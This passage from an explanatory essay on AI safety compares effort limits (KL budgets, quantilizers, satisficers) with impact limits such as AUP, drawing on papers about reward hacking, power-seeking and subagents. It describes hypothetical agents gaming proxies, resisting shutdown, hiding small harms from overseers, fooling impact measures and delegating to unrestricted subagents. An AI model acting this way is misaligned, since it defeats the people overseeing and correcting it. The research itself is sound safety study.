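Developers can set a fixed budget for the KL divergence instead of a penalty, but this also lets the agent make rare events much more likely. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could make a one-in-a-million event happen about 76 per cent of the time. A quantilizer that departs from its base distribution by the same 10 nats has a $q$ of about 1/22,000. It can make no action more than about 22,000 times as likely, so it could make the event happen at most 2.2 per cent of the time. The KL budget allows more because it limits only the average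 *logarithm* of how much more likely the agent makes each action, and even a huge increase adds only a few nats.

The *chi-squared divergence*, written $\chi^2$, is in between. It averages the increase without taking the logarithm, then subtracts one. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76 per cent gives a $\chi^2$ of more than half a million.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

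All of these penalties compare actions, but a small difference in actions can produce a large difference in the resulting state of the world, especially if the agent faces the same choice many times.

Imagine a warehouse robot that passes an unguarded loading dock once a minute. If it drives over the edge, it can't get back. The reference policy goes over the edge on one pass in a thousand. The trained policy cuts the corner to save time and goes over on one pass in a hundred. The divergence at each pass is

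$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}$$

which looks negligible. But over 100 passes, the chance that the robot has gone over the edge is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

for the reference policy and the trained policy respectively.

The divergence over the whole run adds up to 0.89 nats, which is harder to overlook, but the total still doesn't measure the damage. If the robot could drive straight back up a ramp after each fall, it would face the choice all 100 times, and the total would be higher (1.4 nats) even though each fall would matter less. A penalty on actions measures how unusual the robot's choices are, not what they lead to.

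A penalty on the state-visitation distribution would reflect the difference. Under the reference policy, the robot spends on average 4.9 per cent of the run at the bottom of the dock, compared with 37 per cent under the trained policy. If the designers allowed the robot to visit each state at most three times as often as the reference policy does, it could spend no more than about 15 per cent of the run at the bottom.

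Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the two kinds of penalty in theory and experiment. They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy meets. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Let $\tilde{G}$ be how much the trained policy improves on the reference policy by the proxy, and $G$ how much it improves by the true reward, each in standard deviations. They proved that

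$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. For example, with a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward could fall by more than one standard deviation. The guarantee requires that the trained policy never does anything in a situation that the reference policy never does there.

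Penalties on actions have no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues proved this for a family of divergences that includes KL and $\chi^2$, and for any way of scaling them. Their counterexample resembles the loading dock. In one state, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving to another state, from which it can't return. The trained policy doubles that chance. Its gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, but its true reward falls below that of the reference policy.

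They then trained agents on five tasks:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars had to shorten everybody's commute, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moved faster.
- In pandemic control, the agent chose lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put the price of insulin before the patients' health.
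- In a gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes, but it also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

The table shows the true reward in the first four tasks, with $\chi^2$ penalties. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands. Each trained result is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight.

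| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

The penalty on actions prevented the worst results in all four tasks, but in two of them it didn't improve on the reference policy. In the glucose task, an agent that gave only slightly less insulin each time could let its patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The penalty on states and actions together did better in every task than the penalty on actions alone.

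In traffic control, the policy trained with a penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy and did much worse than the one trained with a penalty on actions. This may be because the rewards in that task also depend on the cars' actions, including how sharply they accelerate, and the guarantee for penalties on states alone covers only rewards that don't depend on actions.

The comparison also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. But they found that penalties on states and actions worked over a wider range of weights, so a designer who had to guess the weight would probably still do better with those penalties.

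The distinction doesn't matter for an ordinary chatbot, which receives a prompt and writes one answer, so its choice of answer completely determines which state it reaches. In the chatbot task, the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and to 16.81 with KL, but fell to 9.16 without any penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter once developers trained language models to use tools or hold long conversations. The software-editing agents in Overman and Bayati's tests already work this way.

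A penalty on states is still hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate how unusual each state was. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the resulting agents still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. The penalty should have been very large in those states, but the discriminator had received too little training to detect them. More training greatly reduced these visits.

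Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. They assume the true reward could be any function with a correlation of $r$ to the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst such function. In their tests, this gave better worst-case results than the original method, and a higher average and lower variance across a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The worst-case comparison partly favours their method, because it scores agents on nearly the same quantity that the method optimizes. It also excludes any run in which the agent reached a situation that the reference policy never visits, and those are the runs where the harm could be largest. They report the frequency of such situations separately.

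Even a perfect penalty on states would differ from an impact limit. The penalty measures how much more often the agent reaches a state than the reference policy does. If the reference policy lets patients' glucose swing widely, an agent that keeps it steady departs from the usual states, so the penalty applies to that improvement too.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is one people trust. In practice it is often a model trained to imitate trusted people, and an agent can stay close to that model while acting very differently from the people it imitates.

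Suppose a human assistant would never delete a client's files. A record of the assistant's work doesn't prove this, so a model trained on it gives deletion a probability of 0.1 per cent. The model is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure, the assistant's divergence from the model, which is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the assistant, because it will sometimes delete files.

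Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) build on this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to reach a more worrying result. They consider an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis about the human that fits the data, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For each hypothesis there is another in which the human behaves the same way until some new event happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until that event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

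The second hypothesis is only slightly longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the new event and then switch to pursuing reward almost without restraint. The total divergence from doing so is about 20 bits, however long the agent continues.

More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring even as others become familiar. Developers of self-driving cars have found this with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

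Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral itself played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They had first tried an ordinary penalty, but once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they increased the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn anything.

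With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the imitator itself predicted more silence, so the agent used almost none of its budget to continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

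Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. In longer conversations, the divergence per token was lower, but silences were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's above the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

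A silent teacher is rude but changes little in the world, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. Their ideal imitator is also impossible to build. But the experiment shows that a budget that looks tight can allow a complete change of behaviour. A quantilizer has the same problem if its base distribution is an imitation. If the imitator assigns a 0.01 per cent chance to something people never do, a quantilizer at $q = 0.01$ could do it 1 per cent of the time.

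Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns. If three plausible models put deleting the files at 2 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero, and an agent with a finite budget can never delete them. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. In theory, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the human, with high probability. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that is unsure about everything would have to keep asking for help.

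### Power without maximizing

An effort limit might also restrain change indirectly, by removing the agent's reason to gather power. A maximizer benefits from staying switched on and controlling more resources, because both help with almost any goal, but a less demanding agent might not seek either.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the hope that limiting effort also limits change is too simple. They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four. A maximizer therefore survives under twice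 as many of these goals as it dies under.

Their theorem generalizes this count. If every goal that leads to death can be rearranged in $n$ distinct ways into one that leads to survival, then at least $n$ times as many goals lead to survival as lead to death. The proof does not assume that the agent maximizes, so it also covers an agent that chooses at random and one that picks its direction from a number between 1 and 6. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses death is an exception, because changing the goal does not affect it.

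A quantilizer may or may not share the maximizer's tendency to survive. If its base distribution gives each of Pac-Man's endings a probability of one third and $q$ is one half, it takes the best ending two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. Like the maximizer, it is more likely to survive than to die under four of the six goals.

Now suppose an agent can either accept being switched off or avoid it in one of two ways, and the people behind the base distribution accept it 98 per cent of the time and use each way of avoiding it 1 per cent of the time. At $q = 0.5$, the quantilizer avoids being switched off at most 4 per cent of the time whatever its goal, so it is nearly stubborn. At $q = 0.01$, it takes only the best option, and avoids being switched off under four of the six goals. An effort limit can therefore reduce an agent's tendency to seek power if the people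 behind the base distribution rarely seek it and $q$ isn't too small.

The theorem is weaker evidence about real agents than the paper's title might suggest. It gives rearranged goals equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling them. It also counts the random agent as tending to survive because two of the three endings involve survival, although nobody would say the agent was trying to survive. Turner and Tadepalli's concern about future systems also depends on the speculation that more useful training methods will be more retargetable.

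### No optimization and no action

An agent that does no optimization can still act, though no optimization and no action are easy to confuse. How much harm it does depends on its default behaviour. If one of ten buttons in a control room releases a toxic gas, an agent that presses a button at random releases the gas 10 per cent of the time, while one that copies careful operators might release it one time in a million.

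*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* lists no optimization and no action under the same heading and treats both as similar to its *baseline value*, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. This does little harm when defining a catastrophe, as the paper aims to do, but comparing an effort limit with an impact limit requires separating the two, as the paper's remarks about random actions show. An agent that acts at random would change almost nothing in the building game Minecraft, but random actions could be disastrous in other environments, so the paper rejects them as a general standard.

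It matters even more *what* is random. The paper imagines a Minecraft world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. If somebody fills every cell at random, the result will almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, and everything the players had built is gone. The paper uses worlds like this to explain *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. With $V^\emptyset$ for the baseline value and $V^\perp$ for the orthogonal value, it calls a performance $V$ catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

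$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1 - \eta) V^\emptyset$$

In the paper's small gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a performance of 3.9 has therefore undone half of what people had achieved or would have achieved without it. A robot that breaks a vase also scores below the baseline, but only slightly.

Another problem with using bits as an impact measure is that random actions and random worlds both involve no optimization but differ greatly in impact. In Minecraft, random actions are nearly harmless, while a world of randomly arranged blocks would be a catastrophe. If the default distribution treats all arrangements of blocks as equally likely, this scrambled world is typical and a city is extremely unlikely, so a strict limit on bits would favour the scrambled world.

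The paper also criticizes using a reference policy as the standard, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when they define reward hacking as performing worse than the reference policy. If the reference policy is good, an agent can perform worse than it and still be useful. Conversely, a warehouse robot that copies its reference policy exactly receives no penalty for departing from it and isn't reward hacking by this definition, but it still drives off the loading dock in 9.5 per cent of runs, which it would never do if it stayed switched off.

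## Whether limiting change also limits effort

Designers who trust their impact measure might likewise doubt that they need an effort limit. An agent that has to leave the world roughly as it was can't carry out an enormous plan, so perhaps it has no reason to search for one. This is most plausible for AUP, which penalizes an agent for becoming more capable.

### AUP as a brake on power

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his 2018 post on AUP, Turner describes two ways an action can change what an agent is able to achieve, both of which AUP penalizes. An action can use up something other goals would have needed, as when an agent turns the planet into paperclips. It can also put the agent in a better position to achieve almost any goal, as gaining money or a better general-purpose algorithm would.

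Suppose an agent has to paint a car, and its four auxiliary goals are painting, delivering parcels, playing chess and translating letters. If it does nothing, it could achieve 0.50 on each. The numbers are invented, and the penalty weight is 1.

| Plan | Attainable: painting | Attainable: each other goal | Penalty | Task score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
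| Improve the spraying routine, then paint | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Rent a thousand servers, then paint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

With the penalty, a maximizer that would otherwise rent the servers makes only the narrow improvement. Turner expected roughly this pattern, conjecturing that AUP would heavily penalize general self-improvement, so the agent would make only the small improvements its task required. An improvement is useful to the agent only if it makes the agent more capable at some point before the plan ends, and the penalty should count that gain. But he had no formal treatment of self-improvement, and he noted that an improvement that worked only for the agent's own goal might escape the penalty.

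AUP also gives an agent a reason not to resist being switched off. Once people have switched it off, it can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so its value for each goal is 0. If the agent expects to be switched off when it does nothing, disabling the switch would raise all of these values, and the penalty would be large.

Other impact measures may not have this effect. Relative reachability, for example, doesn't penalize an agent for gaining options. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model side effects using an agent that starts with a guess at its goal and learns the true goal later. The best policy balances scoring well under the guess against keeping the agent able to pursue whatever goal it might receive. That ability is a form of power, and they warn that an agent that maximizes this power might stop people from correcting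 it.

In a test of AUP in two gridworlds, the agent's goal changed after ten steps, and the agent was scored on how well it had done and how well it could still do. Across 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent beat an ordinary one 78 per cent of the time in a world with a crate, but only 49 per cent of the time in a world with a person walking back and forth. A version of AUP that penalized gains in ability and rewarded losses behaved just like the original, so these worlds are probably too simple to show how well AUP restrains an agent that could gain real power.

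### Whether hard thinking counts as impact

An agent can optimize harder by gathering resources, but also by thinking for longer with what it has. Turner suggested that AUP might limit this thinking too, because trying as hard as possible to minimize impact takes energy that the agent could have used for other goals. An agent that accounted for that energy might replace its rule of finding the very best plan with a slightly milder rule.

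He labelled this heavy speculation. He didn't know how to reason about an agent that modifies its own decision rule, and thought the change could be problematic, although he expected an improvement if the agent managed it properly. When he wrote the post, he no longer believed his first suspicion that low impact and mild optimization were "secretly the same problem", but he still found it plausible that some common principle underlies both. His open questions include whether a simpler idea could both produce AUP and solve mild optimization.

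The conjecture works only if the agent treats its own thinking as an action and compares "think for another hour" with "stop thinking now". If it only chooses between acting and doing nothing after an hour of thinking, it has already used the electricity in either case, so that use doesn't affect the choice.

Even then, energy is an imperfect proxy for selection, for the same reason computing time is. Suppose an agent can test a billion random plans per kilowatt-hour. Keeping the best of a billion is about 30 bits of selection. Each further bit doubles the energy required, so 40 bits would take about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which a penalty might well prevent. But with hardware 1,000 times as efficient, 40 bits would take only about one kilowatt-hour. An agent with a good search method may not even need to test plans one at a time.

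Turner's conjecture is therefore most convincing for an agent that searches by brute force on inefficient hardware. An advanced agent would be less likely to have either limitation.

### A small change can take more effort

*“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* groups satisficers with low-impact agents, describing both as attempts to set an absolute limit on how much an agent optimizes, whereas a quantilizer has a relative limit. This grouping makes sense if "how much" means how far the agent pushes the world towards its goal. But an impact limit may require *more* optimization in the sense of selecting among plans.

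Suppose one available plan in 1,000 gets the car painted, and one in 1,000 of those also leaves everything else nearly undisturbed. Finding a plan that paints the car takes about 10 bits of selection, and finding one that also has a low impact takes about 20. Similarly, surgeons who operate through a very small cut disturb less of the body but usually have to plan more carefully.

AUP's penalty for gaining power doesn't prevent this extra search. If the agent already has a large computer, using it to search a million ways to paint the car barely changes how well the agent could deliver parcels or play chess. If the search turned up a powerful general algorithm, AUP should penalize the agent for adopting it. But a trick that only lowers the measured impact of painting this car would hardly change the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

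Turner gives the extreme example of an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He expects its impact budget to stay about the same because the agent keeps recalculating the unit of impact. It might still make several times as many paperclips as a weaker agent by using that budget more efficiently. Restricting impact doesn't make the agent less resourceful, including when it looks for gaps in the impact measure.

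Turner lists several such gaps in AUP. For example, an agent could delay its impact until after the period the penalty covers. It could also build a device that detects when the agent is pursuing an auxiliary goal and shows the agent false observations, so that the goal seems no easier to achieve than before.

His proposed fix, *intent verification*, checks whether each step in a plan helps with the main task. If a step doesn't make the task more achievable than doing nothing would, the agent receives a penalty larger than the task could be worth. Drugging the neighbours doesn't help paint a car, so the check would rule it out. This could remove many strange plans, but the agent would still search as hard as before among the plans that pass. Turner acknowledged that an agent might get around the check if its actions were as broad as "go to the store and buy food", because a single action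 could combine useful steps with harmful ones.

### Small harms, carefully chosen

An impact limit restricts the size of what an agent does without improving its goal. Turner wrote in his post that a safe impact measure might still leave us with arbitrarily intelligent agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. He also expected an agent with a good goal to do smaller things that were still good.

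An AI that answers a landlord's letters and is meant to reduce complaints could delete one tenant's message about a broken heater. This changes hardly anything in the world, but the tenant spends a week in the cold. If the AI compares a million possible deletions and chooses the one least likely to cause trouble, it has optimized very hard to do this small harm.

AUP might even encourage the agent to choose harms that nobody will notice, because people who noticed might switch it off, which would change its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal. Turner expected an AUP agent to do small bad things only if it was practically certain that people wouldn't discover them. He saw this as an advantage, because it would discourage most actions that people disapprove of. This is less reassuring if the agent is very good at predicting what people will notice.

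One deleted message is clearly better than a disaster. But a company might run a million copies of the agent, each with its own impact limit, and the deletions would add up. Lowering the limit reduces the harm each copy can do, but also the useful work it can do. An effort limit might instead make the agent choose an ordinary reply, because human assistants rarely delete tenants' messages.

### A model of goals that leave things out

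*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a mathematical model for calculating what an impact limit achieves. A person cares about $L$ goods and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one good can mean less of another. The designers can include only $J < L$ of these goods in the robot's proxy objective. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

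They prove that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every good the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the robot could use up a little more of it and put the freed resources into a good the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The result may still be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the robot makes things worse than any given level. An omitted good must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when each additional unit of a good adds less value or takes more resources to produce.

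Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. At first the true value rises, because the system can improve those two without giving up much of the others. Later it falls below its starting level, whichever two the designers picked.

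Their first remedy is an ideal impact limit, under which the robot has to keep every good the proxy omits at exactly its original level. The proxy also has to value the included goods correctly, given the fixed amounts of the others. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, so the robot does no harm however hard it optimizes, and in this special case the impact limit makes an effort limit unnecessary for safety. But the robot has to protect a large and unknown set of goods, including ones nobody thought to list.

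### Wheat and woodland

A constructed example with two goods shows what even an ideal impact limit gives up. A farm has 120 hectares, of which 10 are wheat, 90 are woodland and 20 are unused. The true value to the owners is

$$U = \sqrt{\text{wheat}} + \sqrt{\text{woodland}}$$

but the robot's proxy counts only wheat.

| Outcome | Wheat | Woodland | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
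| Robot maximizes wheat | 120 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Robot maximizes wheat but keeps all the woodland | 30 | 90 | 14.96 |
| Robot stops when the two are equal | 60 | 60 | 15.49 |

Without a limit, the robot clears the woodland and leaves the owners worse off than before. With a strict impact limit, it plants only the unused land, which achieves 81 per cent of the greatest possible improvement. To get the rest, it would have to clear exactly 30 hectares of woodland. The robot can't tell from the proxy where to stop, because the sixty-first hectare of wheat adds as much to the score as the sixtieth.

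A penalty for clearing woodland may not make the robot stop at the right point either. Suppose the robot loses $\lambda$ points for each hectare it clears and gains one point for the wheat it plants there. A maximizer will clear nothing if $\lambda$ is above 1 and everything if $\lambda$ is below 1, and no value of $\lambda$ makes it prefer to stop partway.

A penalty that grows faster than the damage can do this. If clearing $x$ hectares costs $\lambda x^2$ points, the robot gains most from clearing

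$$x = \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

hectares, as long as there is that much woodland. At $\lambda = 1/60$, it clears 30 hectares and stops at the best point. The designers would need to know the true value to pick that number, but they have some room for error. Any weight of at least 1/120 does at least as well as the strict limit. At 1/180 or below, the robot clears all the woodland.

If the robot uses the empty land first and wastes nothing, the timing of an early stop also doesn't need to be very precise. Stopping it anywhere between 30 and 90 hectares of wheat gives a true value of at least 14.96. However, a wasteful robot might start by destroying 50 hectares of woodland to gain a tenth of a hectare of wheat. The true value would drop to 9.50 almost immediately, and stopping the robot after that would be too late to prevent the loss.

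### People who decide when to stop

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to check the robot at regular intervals and either change its proxy or switch it off. Stopping the robot this way is a rough limit on effort, because the robot could have improved the world further according to its proxy.

They prove that the only safe choice with a wasteful robot is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never uses up more of a good than it needs to, people can do much better. At each check, people decide which goods they would most like more of, for the resources those goods take, and put them in the proxy. On the farm, another hectare of wheat is at first worth about three times as much as another hectare of woodland. At 60 hectares each, another hectare of either is worth the same, so the owners switch the robot off there. They can find this point, which they couldn't from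 the proxy alone, because they use their own judgement of what they value.

This works only if the robot changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. An impact limit like AUP might therefore help people stop the agent, even though it doesn't specify when the agent should stop.

Checks alone can still get stuck. Suppose the 120 hectares contain four equally important goods with areas of 20, 20, 20 and 60, and the proxy can include only two. The three scarce goods are equally desirable, so the robot might expand two of them by taking land from the other one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the remedies. People put the most and least needed goods in the proxy, and the robot keeps the others fixed while it rebalances those two. The areas change as follows:

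| Step | Areas in hectares | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 20, 20, 60 | 21.16 |
| After one exchange | 40, 20, 20, 40 | 21.59 |
| After two exchanges | 30, 30, 20, 40 | 21.75 |
| After three exchanges | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 21.91 |

They prove that this process leads to the best possible state in their model, although they say both parts would be hard to build. The paper presents its results as support for avoiding impact and for interacting with people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists it among works on limiting optimization power, along with Taylor's paper on quantilizers. Both descriptions are reasonable because one remedy protects the omitted goods and the other keeps the robot from pursuing its proxy to the end.

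### Without a stopping rule

In the model, the proxy is wrong only because it leaves things out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a different mistake, in which the proxy rewards a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. In the paper's main example, a small reward of this kind is enough to make an agent stay at the intermediate step forever.

For instance, a courier robot might earn 100 points per delivery and, by mistake, 5 points for every minute it spends at its charging station. If a delivery takes an hour, the robot earns less than 2 points a minute by working, so it stays at the charger. An impact limit can't correct this, because sitting at a charger changes almost nothing. The limit would at least prevent a worse result, in which the robot takes over other people's chargers to make sure it always has one.

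On the farm, the danger is a gap in the impact limit. Suppose the limit relies on satellite pictures to measure woodland, and the robot discovers that wheat under green netting looks like trees. It can then plant all 120 hectares with no measured loss of woodland, and the true value falls to 10.95. A maximizer has a strong reason to look for such a trick, since it raises the wheat from 30 hectares to 120.

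If a separate rule reliably made the robot stop at 50 hectares, the robot would leave 70 hectares of woodland even with the flawed measure, for a true value of 15.44. So an impact limit without a stopping rule can preserve what it measures correctly and keep an agent from gathering power, but the agent still has a reason to keep searching for changes the measure misses.

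## When the agent gets another agent to do the work

An agent can also get around a limit by handing the work to something the limit doesn't cover. A *subagent* is another agent or program that the first one builds or enlists. A painting robot that is allowed to compare only a few plans could start a second program that compares billions, and a robot that is forbidden to gather power could build another robot that gathers it.

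*Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) called building a powerful subagent "the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", meaning a step that would help with almost any goal. Building one also tends to let the agent get around cruder rules, such as a limit on how much usable energy it may consume or a ban on leaving a certain space.

Delegation can defeat both effort limits and impact limits, but for different reasons. An effort limit is part of how the agent chooses, not part of its goal, so the agent has no reason to build the limit into a subagent. An impact penalty is part of the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to build subagents that keep the penalty low. But some impact measures cover only what the first agent can do, so they may leave out a subagent's effects.

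### Satisficers that build maximizers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a self-improving satisficer has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If both have the goal $U$, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

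The exception is a world where others punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Working out a good plan may be complicated, but an agent that can edit its own code might easily replace "accept a plan that passes" with "take the best plan" and leave the planning to its new self. Armstrong concluded that people should assume a satisficer without very well-programmed rules against this change is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

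The inequality doesn't quite support the word "want" in Armstrong's title. It shows that a maximizer would score at least as well, but a satisficer doesn't need a better score once it has passed the threshold. A commenter asked why it wouldn't stay as it was. Armstrong replied that if staying the same always met the threshold, the agent would never get anything done. So a satisficer that does any work must start below its threshold, and becoming a maximizer is one way to get above it. Whether it does that or just paints the car depends on which option it considers first.

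Sometimes, though, a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. A commenter imagined Sally, a satisficer on a game show who needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected total to the 9 she needs.

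Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole policy in advance, because her policy could be to refuse the first offer. But then she would play the game just as a maximizer would. She also wouldn't rewrite herself if paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing to her, since she would expect 8.5 either way. But an agent with a capped goal is already a maximizer, like the broomstick filling its cauldron. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximizers or tend to become them, depending on the definition.

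Another commenter worried more about the helpers a satisficer might build than about satisficers that rewrite themselves. An effective way to reach a threshold is often to build something that gathers as many resources as it can, and this helper might keep going after the satisficer has stopped.

### Approving of a rule and approving only of that rule

LessWrong's entry on mild optimization describes satisficing as *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*. It is consistent because a satisficer would accept another satisficer as its successor, but it isn't stable because the agent would accept other kinds of successor too. With a threshold of 0.95, it could build a satisficer that scores 0.96 or a maximizer that scores 0.9999. A maximizer would build only the maximizer, so maximizing tends to preserve itself, unlike satisficing.

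Designers could try to forbid the agent from building maximizers, but they would have to define what counts as one. Optimizers range from a thermostat, which pushes a room towards a particular temperature, to a complete subagent, with many kinds in between. According to LessWrong's entry, a satisficer might stay mild if all its thinking used fixed algorithms that definitely don't maximize, and if it never set up any computation more complicated than a pocket calculator. These limits would rule out most of the work people want from an advanced agent. Armstrong warned in 2016 that an imperfect definition of a subagent encourages the agent to build one that skirts the definition.

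The entry suggests counting a subagent's optimization against the agent that created it. Suppose an agent with a limit of five bits chooses between doing a job itself and starting a program that picks the best of a billion plans. The agent's own choice counts as one bit, but the program adds about 30, so the total is far over the limit. The agent could still build a subagent that also optimizes mildly. The rule is sensible, and it would cover an agent that builds a second AI because that takes less effort than doing the work itself. But designers would have to measure the optimization in every process the agent starts.

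### What a quantilizer would delegate

A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, because it can make that plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is in the base distribution. The plan probably scores very well, so it is unlikely only because it is rare in the base distribution.

The protection therefore disappears if people delegate often. In an office where the staff give one job in ten to an AI program, a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ could delegate every job. Its expected harm would still be at most ten times that of the staff, as long as the harm of a plan includes any harm the program goes on to cause. But the designers may have estimated the staff's expected harm from years when the staff used weak programs. If the same command now starts a much stronger program, the old records are little help in predicting what will happen.

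An agent that quantilizes each decision separately could write a maximizer one line of code at a time, using only quite ordinary lines. This is a more realistic form of the danger in the trading example.

### Removing the reason to get help

MIRI's 2016 agenda has a separate topic called *averting instrumental incentives*. An agent has an instrumental incentive to get something if it would help the agent achieve its other goals. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to protect itself and its goal, acquire more resources and use them efficiently, and become better at thinking.

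Taylor and colleagues expected progress on this topic to simplify mild optimization "greatly". Designers could then use the crude method of making a system just capable enough for adequate results, as games companies do with chess opponents. Suppose they let it compare 1,000 plans for each decision, which is about 10 bits of selection. A system with a reason to get more computing power might rent a server and compare a billion plans instead. Without such a reason, it stays within the cap, and the designers can raise the cap gradually until the work is good enough. They might not need a theory of what it means to try only as hard as necessary.

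But removing these incentives is difficult. If designers reward a system for shutting down when people want it to, the system has a reason to make them want it to shut down. A system that is unsure of its true goal, and believes that only its operators know it, might treat them carefully, but only while it remains unsure. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that becomes wrongly convinced that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, and gathers resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

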